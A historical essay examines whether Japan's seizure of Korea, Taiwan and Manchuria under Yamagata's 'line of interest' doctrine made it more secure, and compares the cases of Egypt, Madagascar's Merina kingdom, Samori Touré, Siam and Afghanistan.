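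In 1876 Japan imposed an unequal treaty on Korea, much like those Western powers had imposed on Japan. Four years later the newspaper *Choya shinbun* argued that Japan was building its own Great Wall against Russia and China by supporting Korea's independence. Babicz's *Race, Civilization, and National Security* finds that by then nobody in Japan doubted Korea's importance to Japan's defence. People disagreed about the means, and some wanted Japan to stay neutral even if Russia attacked Korea.

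Yamagata, a general who had created Japan's modern army, set out his doctrine in a memorandum to his ministers in March 1890. Every country, he wrote, has a line of sovereignty, which is its border, and a line of interest, which covers the area beyond the border from which neighbouring forces could threaten it. He argued that guarding the border was no longer enough. If another power's actions within the line of interest put Japan at a disadvantage, Japan had to stop them, by force if nothing else worked. He placed Korea at the centre of Japan's line of interest.

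He proposed neutrality for Korea rather than conquest. Japan and China would jointly guarantee it under international sponsorship, giving Korea a status like that of Switzerland, Belgium, Serbia or Luxembourg. According to Tobe, the other countries concerned, starting with Korea, did not endorse the idea. It might not have worked anyway, since Germany invaded Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914 despite such guarantees.

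Yamagata used the two lines again that December, when he asked Japan's first elected parliament, the Diet, for military funding. He said that defending both lines called for "comparatively large appropriations for our army and navy" (as translated in Japan Society's *Realizing the Meiji Dream, 1890-1905*). So the doctrine was from the start an argument for military spending as well as an assessment of danger.

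### How great was the danger?

Much of the doctrine came from Lorenz von Stein, a scholar of law and government in Vienna whom Yamagata visited during a tour of Europe in 1888 and 1889. *明治期日本における国防戦略転換の背景* (Muranaka 2004), a Japanese study of the country's shift from a defensive to an offensive strategy, draws on the written opinion Stein gave in June 1889. Stein distinguished a state's sphere of power, the area it protects with its own forces, from its sphere of interest, the political and military conditions abroad on which the survival of the sphere of power depended. Yamagata treated the sphere of interest as a geographical area instead.

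Stein also advised Japan to keep Korea neutral and not to occupy it, but later Japanese leaders dropped this limit. He thought neutrality would give Japan every advantage it needed there, and that even a Russian advance into Manchuria, the Chinese region north of Korea, would hardly matter to Japan unless it led to the occupation of Korea.

Yamagata worried most about the Trans-Siberian Railway, which Russia was about to start building. He expected Britain and Russia to fight over India sooner or later. He thought Russia would then rush troops east by rail, seize the important points in Korea and use them as bases for its fleet. Stein was sceptical. He argued that a single track through empty country could fail at any point, and that even if 30,000 soldiers arrived safely, they could not easily overrun Japan.

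Stein was right about the early years of the railway. Russia had fewer than 50,000 soldiers in Siberia in peacetime before construction began, and the first freight trains ran at under 15 kilometres an hour. But Muranaka adds that by the end of the war of 1904–05 the railways had brought about 788,000 Russian soldiers to Manchuria. Yamagata was wrong about how soon the danger would come but right that the railway would allow Russia to keep a huge army in the region.

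That army would still have had to cross the sea. In 1888 Yamagata himself had estimated that even a strong naval power could land no more than two divisions in one voyage, and that Japan could meet them with two or three of its own. Stein thought about 70,000 regular troops, divided between the main harbours and a central reserve, could defend the country. The generals Miura Goro and Soga Sukenori wanted to keep to this kind of defensive strategy.

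Muranaka offers a calculation in Yamagata's favour. Warships from Pusan could reach Tsushima in about two hours, while Japanese ships would need about five from Shimonoseki and longer from Sasebo. An enemy in Korea could therefore attack the island before help arrived. This is a good argument that Tsushima would have been hard to hold, at least if no Japanese squadron was already there, but a much weaker one that Japan as a whole would have lost its independence.

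In an 1881 essay, Fukuzawa Yukichi, a leading advocate of Western learning, compared Japan to a man who had built a stone house while his neighbours, China and Korea, still lived in wooden ones. If their houses caught fire, his would be at risk. In Babicz's account, the owner should persuade his neighbour to rebuild in stone, and Fukuzawa did take Korean students into his school and help Korean reformers. Dower (2008), in *Throwing Off Asia I*, stresses a harsher conclusion in the same essay, that Japan had a right and even a duty to make its neighbours modernise, by force if necessary, for Japan's own sake.

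Korean reformers tried to seize power in December 1884 and failed. A few months later Fukuzawa wrote that Japan should stop waiting for its neighbours and deal with them as Western countries did. His comparison of countries to neighbouring houses could support either teaching the neighbours or taking them over. It also set no limit on expansion, because taking over one house would give Japan new neighbours to worry about.

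### Did the argument cover Taiwan?

Taiwan fits the doctrine badly. The historian Mark Peattie, quoted in the University of Pittsburgh's *Japanese Imperialism and Colonialism*, held that Japan's government deliberately took its colonies for their immediate strategic value, "with the possible exception of Taiwan".

Japan first sent troops to Taiwan in 1874, to punish villagers in the south of the island who had killed 54 shipwrecked people three years earlier. The victims came from the Ryukyu Islands, a small kingdom that paid tribute to both China and Japan. Japan landed about 3,600 soldiers. Few of them died in the fighting, but disease killed more than 500. Okubo, who had opposed an expedition to Korea the year before, went to Beijing and obtained 500,000 taels of silver (a tael was a little over an ounce). The troops then went home.

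No European power was about to take Taiwan when Japan sent its expedition there in 1874. The expedition gave restless former samurai a campaign and helped Japan claim the Ryukyu Islanders as its subjects. Japan annexed the Ryukyu Islands in 1879, which brought its border to within about 110 kilometres of Taiwan. Taiwan plausibly lay within Japan's line of interest only after that.

The expedition also helped create one of the dangers that Yamagata later wanted Japan to arm against. In 1883 he warned that China's forces were becoming a match for those of the Western powers, and that China might use them against Japan because it resented what Japan had done in Taiwan and the Ryukyus.

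After Japan defeated China in 1895, the Treaty of Shimonoseki recognised Korea as independent of China and gave Japan Taiwan, the nearby Pescadores islands and the Liaodong Peninsula in southern Manchuria. Japan and China had fought over Korea, about 1,300 kilometres north of Taiwan, and holding Taiwan did nothing to keep Russia out of Korea. Liaodong fitted Yamagata's argument much better, because it controls the sea approach to Beijing and lies close to Korea's northern border.

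The best security argument for taking Taiwan was that another power might take it first. France had landed troops in the north of the island during its war with China in 1884 and 1885, and had briefly held the Pescadores. A European naval base there would have threatened Japan's shipping to the south. But this threat was hypothetical, and Yamagata had not raised it in 1890. Prestige, the navy's wish for a southern base and the opportunity created by Japan's victory over China explain the choice at least as well.

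### Treaty revision came first

If colonies gained Japan equal treatment, the unequal treaties are the best place to look for the effect. The Japan Society's account suggests such a link, saying that after adopting a constitution in 1889, Japan applied the lessons of imperialism to convince the West that it was modern, and that this worked.

The dates make it very hard to accept that military victory or an overseas colony won Japan this concession from Britain. Britain agreed to give up its own courts in Japan in a new treaty signed on 16 July 1894. Japanese and Chinese warships first fought on 25 July, and Japan did not acquire Taiwan until the following spring.

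Reform within Japan is a better explanation. Western governments had long said they could not subject their citizens to Japanese judges until Japan had laws and courts they recognised. By 1894 Japan had a constitution and a new criminal code. The treaty would not take effect for at least five years, and Japan promised to have its remaining legal codes in force by then. Britain also had a reason to be friendly, since it was watching Russia extend its railway across Asia.

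Conquest may have helped Japan secure later treaty revisions. Several other powers revised their treaties only during or after the war with China, and they may have moved faster because Japan was winning. Foreigners lost their exemption from Japanese courts in 1899. Japan gained full control over its tariffs in 1911, a year after it annexed Korea, but the treaties of the 1890s were due to expire that year anyway.

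Another change in Japan's diplomatic rank fits the theory only in part. In December 1905 Britain raised its legation in Tokyo to an embassy, a status then reserved mainly for relations between great powers. Japan had held Taiwan for ten years by then, but it had defeated Russia only that summer. As with Ethiopia after Adwa, the powers seem to have responded more to a victory over a European army than to having colonies.

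### From the war with China to the alliance with Britain

In the spring of 1894 Korea's government asked China for troops to help put down a peasant uprising. Japan sent a larger force uninvited, seized the royal palace in Seoul in July and went to war with China in the name of protecting Korea. By the following April Japan had destroyed China's northern fleet and taken Port Arthur, the naval base at the tip of the Liaodong Peninsula.

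The danger from China fell sharply. Tobe points out that when the war began, Japan still had to plan for the Chinese navy winning control of the sea and landing an army in Japan. After 1895, Japan no longer had to plan for this.

China also had to pay an indemnity of 200 million taels, and later another 30 million for the return of Liaodong. Together these came to about 360 million yen, more than four times the Japanese government's annual spending before the war. Most of the money went to the army and navy, and it helped pay for British-built battleships that Japan later used against Russia. The indemnity is the best evidence that conquest gave Japan the means to defend itself, but it came from defeating China, and Japan would have received it without taking any land. Taiwan itself needed subsidies from Tokyo for most of its first decade as a colony.

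Six days after the two sides signed the peace treaty, Russia, Germany and France "advised" Japan to return Liaodong to China, in what became known as the Triple Intervention. Japan could not fight three European navies and gave way in early May. Russia leased the southern end of the peninsula, including Port Arthur, in the 1898 round of compensation.

The indemnity China owed Japan helped Russia move into Manchuria. China had to borrow to pay it, and Russia arranged and guaranteed the first large loan. In 1896 China signed a secret alliance with Russia against Japan and let Russia build a railway straight across Manchuria. Japan's victory had weakened China and given it good reason to turn to Russia, a stronger neighbour.

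The same thing happened in Korea. In October 1895 a group of Japanese murdered the Korean queen, who had looked to Russia for help against Japan. Miura Goro, the Japanese minister in Seoul, organised the killing. He was the general who had once argued for a purely defensive strategy. In February 1896 King Gojong fled to the Russian legation, where he stayed for a year while Russia gained influence and economic concessions. Yamagata then went to Moscow and offered to divide Korea into two spheres of influence, but Russia declined.

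So the threat to Japan was greater in 1898 than in 1894. Babicz writes that the victory over China "did not solve anything", because the Russians replaced the Chinese. This is a slight overstatement, since Japan had gained a much stronger navy, and Russia had started its railway before the war and would probably have pushed into Manchuria at some point. But by defeating China, Japan had removed the one country that might have joined it in guaranteeing Korea's neutrality.

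Russia occupied Manchuria in 1900, during an international campaign against the Boxers, a Chinese movement that attacked foreigners. This alarmed Britain as well as Japan, and the two countries signed an alliance on 30 January 1902. Each promised to stay neutral if the other fought one country, and to join the war if a second country joined the enemy. So if France, Russia's ally, helped Russia fight Japan, it would have to fight Britain too.

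The alliance with Britain immediately reduced the danger of another joint intervention. Britain wanted it because Japan had a strong fleet in waters where the Royal Navy was stretched, and because both countries feared Russia. Taiwan had little to do with Britain's decision, but the war of 1894–95 did help, because the indemnity had paid for ships and Japan had fought skilfully.

### The war with Russia and the annexation of Korea

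In 1903 Japan's cabinet described Korea as a knife pointing at the heart of Japan. It offered to accept Russia's position in Manchuria if Russia accepted Japan's in Korea. Russia wanted a neutral zone in northern Korea and a promise that Japan would not use Korean land for military purposes. The talks failed, and Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur in February 1904.

Korea had declared itself neutral in January, fourteen years after Yamagata proposed a neutral Korea. Japanese troops landed anyway and marched through the country on their way to Manchuria.

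Japan beat Russia because it controlled the sea and had better supply lines, while Russia was fighting at the end of a very long railway as revolution broke out at home. In May 1905, in the strait beside Tsushima, Japan destroyed the fleet that Russia had sent from the Baltic. Japan had not ruled Korea before the war, so the conquest of Korea cannot explain the victory that led to it.

In this case the threat clearly fell. Tobe says no country could compete with Japan's navy in the western Pacific after 1905, and that Japan no longer had to plan for an attack on its own territory. Russia could no longer realistically expect to build a naval base in southern Korea. But the Russian army was intact, and Japan had borrowed heavily abroad to pay for the war with Russia and received no indemnity.

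The other powers then agreed to let Japan have Korea. On 27 July 1905 the prime minister, Katsura Taro, met William Howard Taft, the American secretary of war, in Tokyo. Katsura said that Japan had no aggressive designs on the Philippines, which the United States had taken from Spain. He added that if Korea were left alone, it would again make rash agreements with other powers and draw Japan into another war. Taft replied that, in his own opinion, Japanese control over Korea's foreign relations was a logical result of the war with Russia and would help to keep the peace.

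President Theodore Roosevelt confirmed every word Taft had said. The memorandum of the conversation lay unnoticed in the archives until 1924, when the historian Tyler Dennett presented it as a secret pact. Most historians now think he exaggerated, since Taft and Katsura only stated existing policies and signed no agreement. Many Koreans see the exchange as a betrayal, because the United States had promised in an 1882 treaty to use its "good offices" if another power treated Korea unjustly.

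The Taft-Katsura memorandum did little to make Japan safer, because the United States had no plans to defend Korea. It mattered more as a sign of Japan's standing among the great powers. Britain accepted Japanese control of Korea when it renewed the alliance that August, and Russia did so in the September peace treaty. Twenty years after the Berlin Conference, an Asian state was settling Korea's future with the great powers, and Korea had no part in the talks.

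Japan made Korea a protectorate in November 1905 and annexed it in August 1910. By then it controlled Korea's foreign relations, army and courts. In a secret convention in 1907, Japan and Russia had divided Manchuria into a Russian north and a Japanese south, and Russia had promised not to interfere in Korea. Japan had therefore already dealt with any foreign threat that annexation could have removed. Some Koreans asked for union, notably the Iljinhoe, a society that had helped Japan during the Russo-Japanese War, but many more resisted, and Japan had to keep troops in Korea to control them.

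The two wars probably kept Korea out of Russian hands. Japan was much safer in 1910 than in 1890, mainly because of its fleet, its alliance with Britain and its agreement with Russia. None of these depended on owning Taiwan or annexing Korea. There is little evidence that Japan would have lost its independence if Russia had taken Korea. Japan would have faced a dangerous neighbour across a narrow sea and paid more for defence. These would have been serious problems, but much less severe than partition.

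### The line of interest moves to Manchuria

Japan's leaders widened their territorial aims before they had won the war with Russia. About six months into the war, the foreign minister, Komura Jutaro, proposed making Korea a protectorate within Japan's sphere of sovereignty and Manchuria the new sphere of interest. He reasoned that Russia had refused Japan's moderate demands, so Japan should now ask for more.

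In Tobe's view, this turned a defensive idea into an expansionist one. Yamagata had asked what Japan needed to prevent an attack from Korea, while Komura asked what it should get for having fought. But both men used the same two terms, and anyone who accepted Yamagata's reasoning could easily defend Komura's step by arguing that Korea, now Japanese territory in all but name, needed a protective zone of its own.

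Japan adopted its first formal defence policy in 1907 and made attack its basic principle. As Tobe puts it, Japan now had to defend an empire, not just the Japanese islands. The country was safer than before, but it planned to fight further from home.

*General Katsura Tarö and the Japanese Empire in East Asia, 1874-1913* (Lone 1989) also describes a cycle in which overseas interests required larger forces to defend them, the army and navy fought over the budget, and relations with other powers worsened. Katsura, who was prime minister during the 1902 alliance with Britain, the war with Russia and the annexation of Korea, came to see this. After 1905 he often refused the army the expansion it wanted, put economic development ahead of military aims and was willing to consider developing Manchuria jointly with Americans. Lone thinks few other army leaders understood the problem.

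### Ishibashi's case for giving up the empire

The boldest criticism came from the *Toyo Keizai Shimpo*, an economic weekly that had criticised military and colonial expansion since its first issue in 1895. Matsumoto's history of the magazine during Japan's wars of 1931 to 1945, *『東洋経済新報』と15年戦争* (松本, 1986), cites a recollection that almost every prominent businessman of 1925 had read it from the beginning.

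Its editor Miura Tetsutaro argued in 1913 that Japan should leave Manchuria. He thought holding the region would cost more than it brought in, encourage Western powers to take parts of China and endanger the alliance with Britain. Japan might then need a navy to match Britain's and an army to match Russia's, and it could afford neither. His alternative, which he called the "Small Japan Policy", was growth through industry, trade and individual freedom. He also warned that expansion would bring soldiers into government.

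Ishibashi Tanzan, who worked under Miura and later ran the magazine, extended the argument to the whole empire. In July and August 1921, as the powers prepared for a conference on naval arms in Washington, he called on Japan to give up Manchuria, free Korea and Taiwan, and abandon its special privileges in China. *Releasing Overseas Territories Increases the Status of Japan in the International World* (Suzumura, Yoo and colleagues, 2011) summarises his case, which rested largely on figures.

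Ishibashi began with trade. Japan's total trade with the United States, India and Britain was about 2.7 times its trade with Korea, Taiwan and the Kwantung Leased Territory, the part of Liaodong it had taken over from Russia. In official returns for 1920, trade with the United States came to about 1,438 million yen, with British India to 587 million and with Britain to 330 million, about 2,355 million in all. By Ishibashi's ratio, trade with the three territories was about 870 million.

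Intervention in China had not paid either. Ishibashi calculated that Japan's trade with China had grown only a third as much as its trade with the United States, according to *石橋湛山の合理的思考と国益としての小日本主義* (Suzumura 2010), a Japanese study of his reasoning. China also supplied less iron and coal than people assumed.

Many Japanese believed that a crowded country needed land for its people. Ishibashi answered that Japan's population had grown by about 9.5 million between 1905 and 1918, while only about 800,000 Japanese, equal to about a twelfth of that increase, had moved to the overseas territories.

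He replied to Yamagata that Japan needed its large forces because it had colonies to defend, and that the colonies did not protect it. He thought that giving them up would also bring Japan a kind of power it could not buy. Britain and the United States would find it hard to justify their own empires, people in India and Egypt would demand the same freedom as Koreans and Taiwanese, and weak nations everywhere would see Japan as a friend.

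Ishibashi was not a pacifist, and he argued mainly from Japan's interests. He wrote that if Britain or the United States kept oppressing weaker peoples, Japan should lead those peoples in a war against them, and he was sure Japan would win. Suzumura notes that Ishibashi also saw Japan as a parent and China as its child. The weakest part of his case is his confidence that other nations would be grateful to Japan.

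The trade figures are strong evidence about prosperity but only partial evidence about security. A government might accept a loss on a colony that kept a dangerous rival away, so low trade with Korea does not prove that Korea was useless for defence. Japan's larger trade was with countries that could cut it off, as the United States did with oil in 1941. But the colonies could not have replaced that oil, and American leaders cut it off because of Japan's expansion. Russia, the rival Yamagata had feared, was unusually weak in 1921 after revolution and civil war, so Japan would have run less risk than usual by leaving then.

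The obstacle to leaving Manchuria was at least as much emotional as strategic. Masuda (増田), in *石橋湛山の“満州放棄論”*, an article on Ishibashi's proposal to abandon the region, writes that the Japanese public saw it as sacred ground, for which Japan had spent two billion yen and lost 100,000 lives. Staying could not recover the money or the lives, but each sacrifice made it harder for politicians to suggest leaving.

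### Manchuria, north China and the Pacific

Japan pulled back for a time. Its prime minister, Hara Takashi, declared in 1920 that the country now had no choice but to build its strength through international trade. By the end of 1922 Japan had withdrawn its troops from the Chinese province of Shandong and from most of Siberia, where it had intervened in the Russian civil war. It also accepted limits on its navy at the Washington conference. But the same settlement ended its alliance with Britain, and in 1923 a new defence policy named the United States as the most likely enemy. Tobe finds the stated reasons for that choice far-fetched.

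In September 1931 officers of the Kwantung Army, which guarded Japan's railway zone in Manchuria, blew up a piece of track, blamed the Chinese and used the explosion as an excuse to seize the region. The cabinet had not approved the plan. Ishiwara Kanji, one of the plot's leaders, wanted a stronger position against the Soviet Union. In 1932 Japan set up a puppet state there called Manchukuo.

The conquest of Manchuria had the opposite effect to the one Ishiwara intended. Northern Manchuria had been a buffer between the Japanese and the Soviets. Once Japanese troops moved in, the Soviet Union sent large reinforcements to the Far East. By 1935 Japan's forces in Korea and Manchuria together were less than 30 percent the size of the Soviet forces facing them. Tobe concludes that Japan's position was worse than before the conquest. This is the clearest case in which land taken for security increased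 the threat Japan faced.

Manchukuo then needed protection too. The army tried to turn north China into another buffer by setting up local governments under its influence, which helped unite the Chinese against Japan. The revised defence policy of 1936 listed the United States, the Soviet Union, China and, for the first time, Britain as possible enemies. Miura Tetsutaro had warned that expansion would lead to something like this when Japan had fewer enemies.

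A clash near Beijing in July 1937 grew into a full war with China. Ishiwara, by then head of operations on the army's general staff, opposed sending more troops because he feared the Soviet Union would intervene. Other officers overruled him, and later officers ignored him, much as he had ignored the government in 1931. In 1939 the Soviet army defeated a Japanese force at Khalkhin Gol, on the border between Manchukuo and Mongolia.

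Japan could neither win in China nor risk war with the Soviet Union. Germany's defeat of France and the Netherlands in 1940 left their Southeast Asian colonies, which had oil and rubber, with little protection. Japanese troops occupied the south of French Indochina in July 1941, and the United States, Britain and the Dutch authorities cut off trade in response, including oil. Japan attacked all three in December. Bombers flying from Taiwan destroyed American aircraft in the Philippines, so the island was valuable as a base, but for an attack that helped to ruin Japan. Tobe remarks that Japan had never seriously studied how to fight a long war against these powers, apart from the navy's plans for a war with the United States.

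About three million Japanese died between 1937 and 1945. American bombers destroyed most of Japan's large cities, two of them with atomic bombs. In August 1945 the Soviet army overran Manchuria within days. Japan lost Taiwan, Korea and its other overseas territories. American-led forces occupied the country until 1952, the kind of foreign control Yamagata had set out to prevent.

### Did the collapse follow from the original argument?

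On one view, each time Japan secured its line of interest, it came to treat that area as its own and looked for a new zone to protect it. After Korea it looked to southern Manchuria, and then to north China. Yamagata's definition of the line of interest sets no limit on this expansion, since there is always some area from which a neighbour could threaten the outermost territory. Muranaka traces both wars over Korea and the offensive policy of 1907 directly to Yamagata's doctrine.

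On the other view, later leaders chose the path to 1945 and could have chosen differently. Yamagata had asked for a neutral Korea, and Stein had told him that Japan could tolerate even a Russian Manchuria. Katsura saw the drawbacks of expansion, and the governments of the early 1920s gave up territory without harming Japan. The world depression after 1929, which cut Japan's exports and discredited the politicians who had relied on trade, also had nothing to do with the line of interest.

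The second view fits the events better, at least up to 1931, because Japan held Korea and southern Manchuria for a quarter of a century without trying to conquer China. But Yamagata's doctrine made expansion easy to justify. It also made retreat hard to defend, since any withdrawal could look like the loss of a protective zone. He also helped make the army independent of civilian government. In 1878 he made its general staff answerable to the emperor alone, and in 1900, as prime minister, he required army and navy ministers to be serving officers. Army officers chose to conquer Manchuria in 1931, and the cabinet could not stop them, partly because of his rules.

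Japan's history after the war seems to prove Ishibashi right, since the country became far richer without colonies than it had been with them. But Tobe notes that the United States took over Japan's old role in Korea, kept hostile forces out of at least the southern half, and protected Japan with its nuclear weapons. Japan could do without an empire partly because a much stronger ally was guarding the area that Yamagata had worried about.

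## Did other threatened states that conquered their neighbours survive?

Ethiopia and Japan conquered their neighbours and stayed independent, but several other states that tried this lost their independence. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, about sixty years after Egypt had conquered Sudan. France annexed the Merina kingdom of Madagascar in 1896 and captured the West African ruler Samori Touré in 1898. Two other cases are mixed. Siam (now Thailand) stayed independent but gave up many of its outlying territories. Afghanistan's ruler subdued the peoples of the interior with British money and arms, while Britain controlled his foreign relations.

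### Curtin's secondary empires

The American historian Philip Curtin used the term secondary empire for an empire built by a non-European state that conquered its neighbours with imported European weapons. As in Ethiopia, guns that European armies had discarded gave a ruler with access to a port a great advantage over peoples further inland.

This advantage did not hold in a war with Europe, because the guns that won battles in the interior were usually out of date by European standards, and European governments could stop the supply. A secondary empire's conquests could therefore help it against a European army only if they brought something more, such as money, soldiers or diplomatic standing.

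The term also makes these empires sound like a by-product of European expansion. *Africa's revolutionary nineteenth century and the idea of the 'scramble'* proposes that partition was part of a longer transformation of African politics, armies and economies, which Africans largely shaped themselves. On that view, many rulers expanded for their own reasons, not necessarily for safety from Europe. Egypt and the Merina kingdom began their conquests for gold, slaves or trade routes. Their histories show whether conquest helped a threatened state, but they are a weaker test of conquest as a deliberate plan to escape partition.

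### Egypt in Sudan

Egypt belonged to the Ottoman Empire, but Muhammad Ali, who became its governor in 1805, increasingly ran it as his own state. In July 1820 he sent about 4,000 men up the Nile under his son Ismail Kamil, who conquered the kingdom of Sennar. A second force, under Muhammad Ali's son-in-law, took Kordofan, further west.

Muhammad Ali wanted gold, and slaves for a modern army. *Dobytie Sudánu vojskami Muhammada cAlího (1820–1824)*, a Slovak study of the two campaigns, concludes that he achieved neither aim. According to Country Studies, 30,000 Sudanese slaves went to Egypt for military training within a year of the conquest, but large numbers died of disease. He then turned to conscripting Egyptian peasants.

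Muhammad Ali took Syria with this peasant army in the 1830s and twice beat the sultan's forces. Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia forced him out of Syria in 1840. The next year the sultan made Egypt a hereditary possession of Muhammad Ali's family. Fahmy's *The era of Muhammad 'Ali Pasha, 1805-1848* treats this grant as the outcome of Egypt's growing independence. Conquest had gained Muhammad Ali some security, because he could exchange Syria for a firmer hold on Egypt. But Sudan had contributed little to this, and the settlement limited his army to 18,000 men.

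His grandson, also called Ismail, ruled from 1863 to 1879. According to Warburg, he extended Egyptian rule south to the Great Lakes and west to Bahr al-Ghazal and Darfur. Ismail also sent the armies that Emperor Yohannes destroyed in Ethiopia in 1875 and 1876. During his reign, Egypt's debt rose from about £3 million to more than £90 million. Most of the borrowed money went on railways, canals, palaces and interest on earlier loans, so Sudan did not cause Egypt's bankruptcy. But Sudan's revenue rarely covered its costs, and the defeats in Ethiopia came just as Ismail was running out of credit.

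Egypt stopped paying its creditors in 1876, and British and French officials took control of its finances. Three years later the European powers persuaded the sultan to depose Ismail. Cuts to the army angered Egyptian officers. One of them, Ahmed Urabi, had served in the Ethiopian campaign, and he led a revolt against foreign control. Britain sent a fleet and an army, and defeated him in September 1882. Egypt's troops in Sudan could not have helped him much, since they were already fighting the Mahdist revolt, which ended Egyptian rule there in 1885.

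Rivalry between Britain and France affected how Britain ruled Egypt but did not keep the country independent. *The World and the West* (Curtin 2000) explains that European diplomacy made it awkward for Britain either to annex Egypt or to leave. Britain therefore ruled through a "consul general", and Egypt was legally part of the British Empire only from 1914 to 1922.

### The Merina kingdom of Madagascar

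The Merina lived in the central highlands of Madagascar and had no port. Their kings bought arms with the money they made selling slaves to European merchants, who shipped the slaves to the sugar islands of Mauritius and Réunion. Rivals along the road to the coast could stop this trade. *Empire et adoption de l'autarcie, 1810-1826* (Campbell, 2026) puts the kingdom's export earnings at about $200,000 in 1810 and only $1,500 in 1820, after a war had disrupted shipping and a coastal ruler had blocked the road. Radama I, king from 1810 to 1828, therefore had good reason to want control of the coast.

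Robert Farquhar, the British governor of Mauritius, signed a treaty with Radama in October 1817 and renewed it in 1820. Farquhar recognised him as king of all Madagascar, though Radama ruled only a small part of it, and promised military aid to conquer the rest. In return, Radama had to stop exporting slaves. Britain would compensate him with money and goods worth $20,000 a year.

The bargain cost Radama far more than it brought in. Campbell calculates that he received about $105,000 between 1820 and 1826, some $35,000 less than Britain had promised. Selling the crown's own slaves would have earned him at least $1 million over the same period. Unlike Menelik, Radama had given up the trade in captives that could have paid for arms, and from 1823 he had to pay cash for extra gunpowder.

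Radama expanded anyway, and raised his standing army from 12,000 to 17,500 men between 1822 and 1824. Nearly half of the Merina conscripts died each year, mostly from malaria and hunger. They served without pay, and the small farmers he recruited them from also paid a special army tax. Conscription also left fewer men to grow food. Radama had promised his nobles plunder to make up for the lost slave trade, and his senior officers stripped the conquered provinces so thoroughly that there was little left to tax.

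Even the ports the Merina controlled were a disappointment. Most foreign merchants had to pay a 10 percent duty there and could no longer buy slaves, so many went elsewhere. The share of Réunion's merchant ships trading at ports outside Merina control rose from 42 percent in 1819 to 61 percent in 1823. By 1825 Radama firmly held only about a third of the island.

In 1822 Farquhar told the British agent at Radama's court to ask for copies of any letters Radama exchanged with other governments about the sovereignty of Madagascar. Radama became convinced that Britain, his ally, meant to colonise the island. In 1826 he rejected free trade and tried to build up industry under state control, a policy that his widow and successor, Ranavalona I, continued.

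The kingdom then lasted another seventy years. Its garrison at Toamasina, on the east coast, drove off a British and French landing in 1845, and in 1868 France signed a treaty that recognised the Merina queen as queen of Madagascar. But conquest did not win the Merina lasting recognition. They had never fully subdued the Sakalava in the west, and in 1883 France used its treaties with some Sakalava chiefs, dating from the early 1840s, as one of its grounds for war.

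Weapons and Warfare recounts that the peace of December 1885 gave France the port of Antsiranana, an indemnity of 10 million francs and an ill-defined protectorate over Madagascar. The Merina kingdom borrowed from a Paris bank to pay the indemnity and pledged the customs revenue of its main ports. Rainilaiarivony, prime minister from 1864 to 1895, tried to hold France off by diplomacy, but Esoavelomandroso (2021), in *Madagascar de 1880 à 1939*, judges that his efforts failed. In August 1890 Britain accepted the French protectorate, and France accepted a British one over Zanzibar. The great powers usually compensated each other in this way, and this exchange left the Merina with no great power to turn to.

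France invaded Madagascar in 1895. Its main force landed at Mahajanga, a port the Merina had held since Radama's time, and marched inland through malarial lowlands. Disease killed thousands of the invaders, while Merina soldiers killed only a few dozen. Malaria in the conquered lowlands slowed the French, but it would have done so even if the Merina had never ruled there. The capital fell in September, and France annexed the island in August 1896.

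Campbell blames the Merina kingdom's failure on natural disasters and on the forced labour that its rulers demanded for their empire. He rejects the older picture of a united, progressive kingdom that outsiders destroyed. Britain's agreement with France also hurt the Merina, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain accepted Italy's claim to Ethiopia in much the same way in 1891 and Menelik still had an army that could win.

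### Samori Touré's two states

Samori Touré came from a trading family in what is now Guinea and built a large state near the upper Niger in the 1870s. Conquest brought him gold, ivory and captives, which he exchanged for horses from the north and guns from the British port of Freetown. At his height he had perhaps 30,000 infantry. Most carried muskets, but several thousand had modern rifles, and his blacksmiths learned to copy French ones.

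Samori's expansion also created enemies and overstretched his army. In 1887 he began a siege of Sikasso, the capital of a neighbouring kingdom, that lasted more than a year and failed. He demanded so much food and so many porters for it that much of his own state rose against him in 1888. By then the French had been on the Niger for five years. In 1887 they had signed a treaty with him that they believed made his state a protectorate, though Samori seems to have understood it as an alliance.

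France attacked in earnest in 1891. Over the next few years Samori moved his army and many of his subjects east, burned crops and villages behind him to deny the French food, and conquered a second state in the north of what is now Ivory Coast. He used conquest to escape a European army more directly than Menelik or Radama did, and it gained him about six years.

But the move cut him off from his suppliers. French troops closed the road to Freetown in 1893. The colonial powers had also agreed in Brussels in 1890 to restrict the sale of modern rifles in most of tropical Africa, so Samori struggled to replace lost guns and cartridges. France had a reason to help Menelik against Italy, but no power had a reason to help Samori against France.

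Samori's new territory lay between growing French and British colonies. France took Sikasso in May 1898 and settled its border disputes with Britain in the region that June. Samori retreated west towards Liberia with a starving army. French soldiers captured him in September and exiled him to Gabon, where he died in 1900. His second state had prolonged the war, but it could not replace the trade that had armed his first, and he had little time to win over the people he had just conquered.

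### Siam's dependencies

Siam took little new land in this period but tightened its hold on territories where it already had some authority. Lao and Malay princes around its edges governed their own people and sent tribute to Bangkok. The Malay rulers sent small trees made of gold and silver. Some Lao princes had also paid tribute to Vietnam, and once France controlled Vietnam, French officials claimed those princes' lands on Vietnam's behalf.

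King Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, sent commissioners and troops to the outlying territories and gradually replaced the princes' tax collectors and judges with his own. This was sensible when colonial powers judged claims to territory by effective occupation, but it did not stop France. In July 1893 French gunboats forced their way past the forts at the mouth of the Chao Phraya river and anchored at Bangkok. Siam had to give up the land east of the Mekong, which became most of French Laos, and pay an indemnity.

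Siam later ceded Lao territory west of the Mekong in 1904 and three Cambodian provinces in 1907. In 1909 it transferred its rights over the Malay states of Kedah, Perlis, Kelantan and Terengganu to Britain. It kept other places that it had brought under direct rule, including Chiang Mai in the north and Pattani in the Malay south.

Siam did gain something from the last two agreements. France gave up some of its legal privileges in Siam in 1907, and in 1909 Britain gave up many of its own and lent Siam £4 million for a railway. Chulalongkorn had therefore been able to trade his dependencies and keep the centre of his kingdom. Japan had persuaded Britain to surrender its courts there without having to cede any land, so Siam gave up more to revise its treaties, but this was better than losing the territory and getting nothing in return.

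Siam's position between British Burma and French Indochina probably mattered more. Neither Britain nor France wanted a long border with the other. In January 1896 they agreed that neither would send troops into the Chao Phraya basin, the heart of Siam, without the other's consent. The agreement did not cover the Malay states or the northeast. Siam was safest in the area that the two powers wanted as a buffer, and its efforts to control its outer territories had little effect on where they drew the limits of that area.

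### Afghanistan under Abdur Rahman

Britain invaded Afghanistan in 1878 because it feared Russian influence there. In 1880 it recognised Abdur Rahman Khan as amir, or ruler, on condition that he had political relations with no foreign power except Britain. In return Britain offered help against unprovoked attack. From 1883 it paid him 1.2 million rupees a year, which it raised to 1.8 million in 1893. It also gave him guns.

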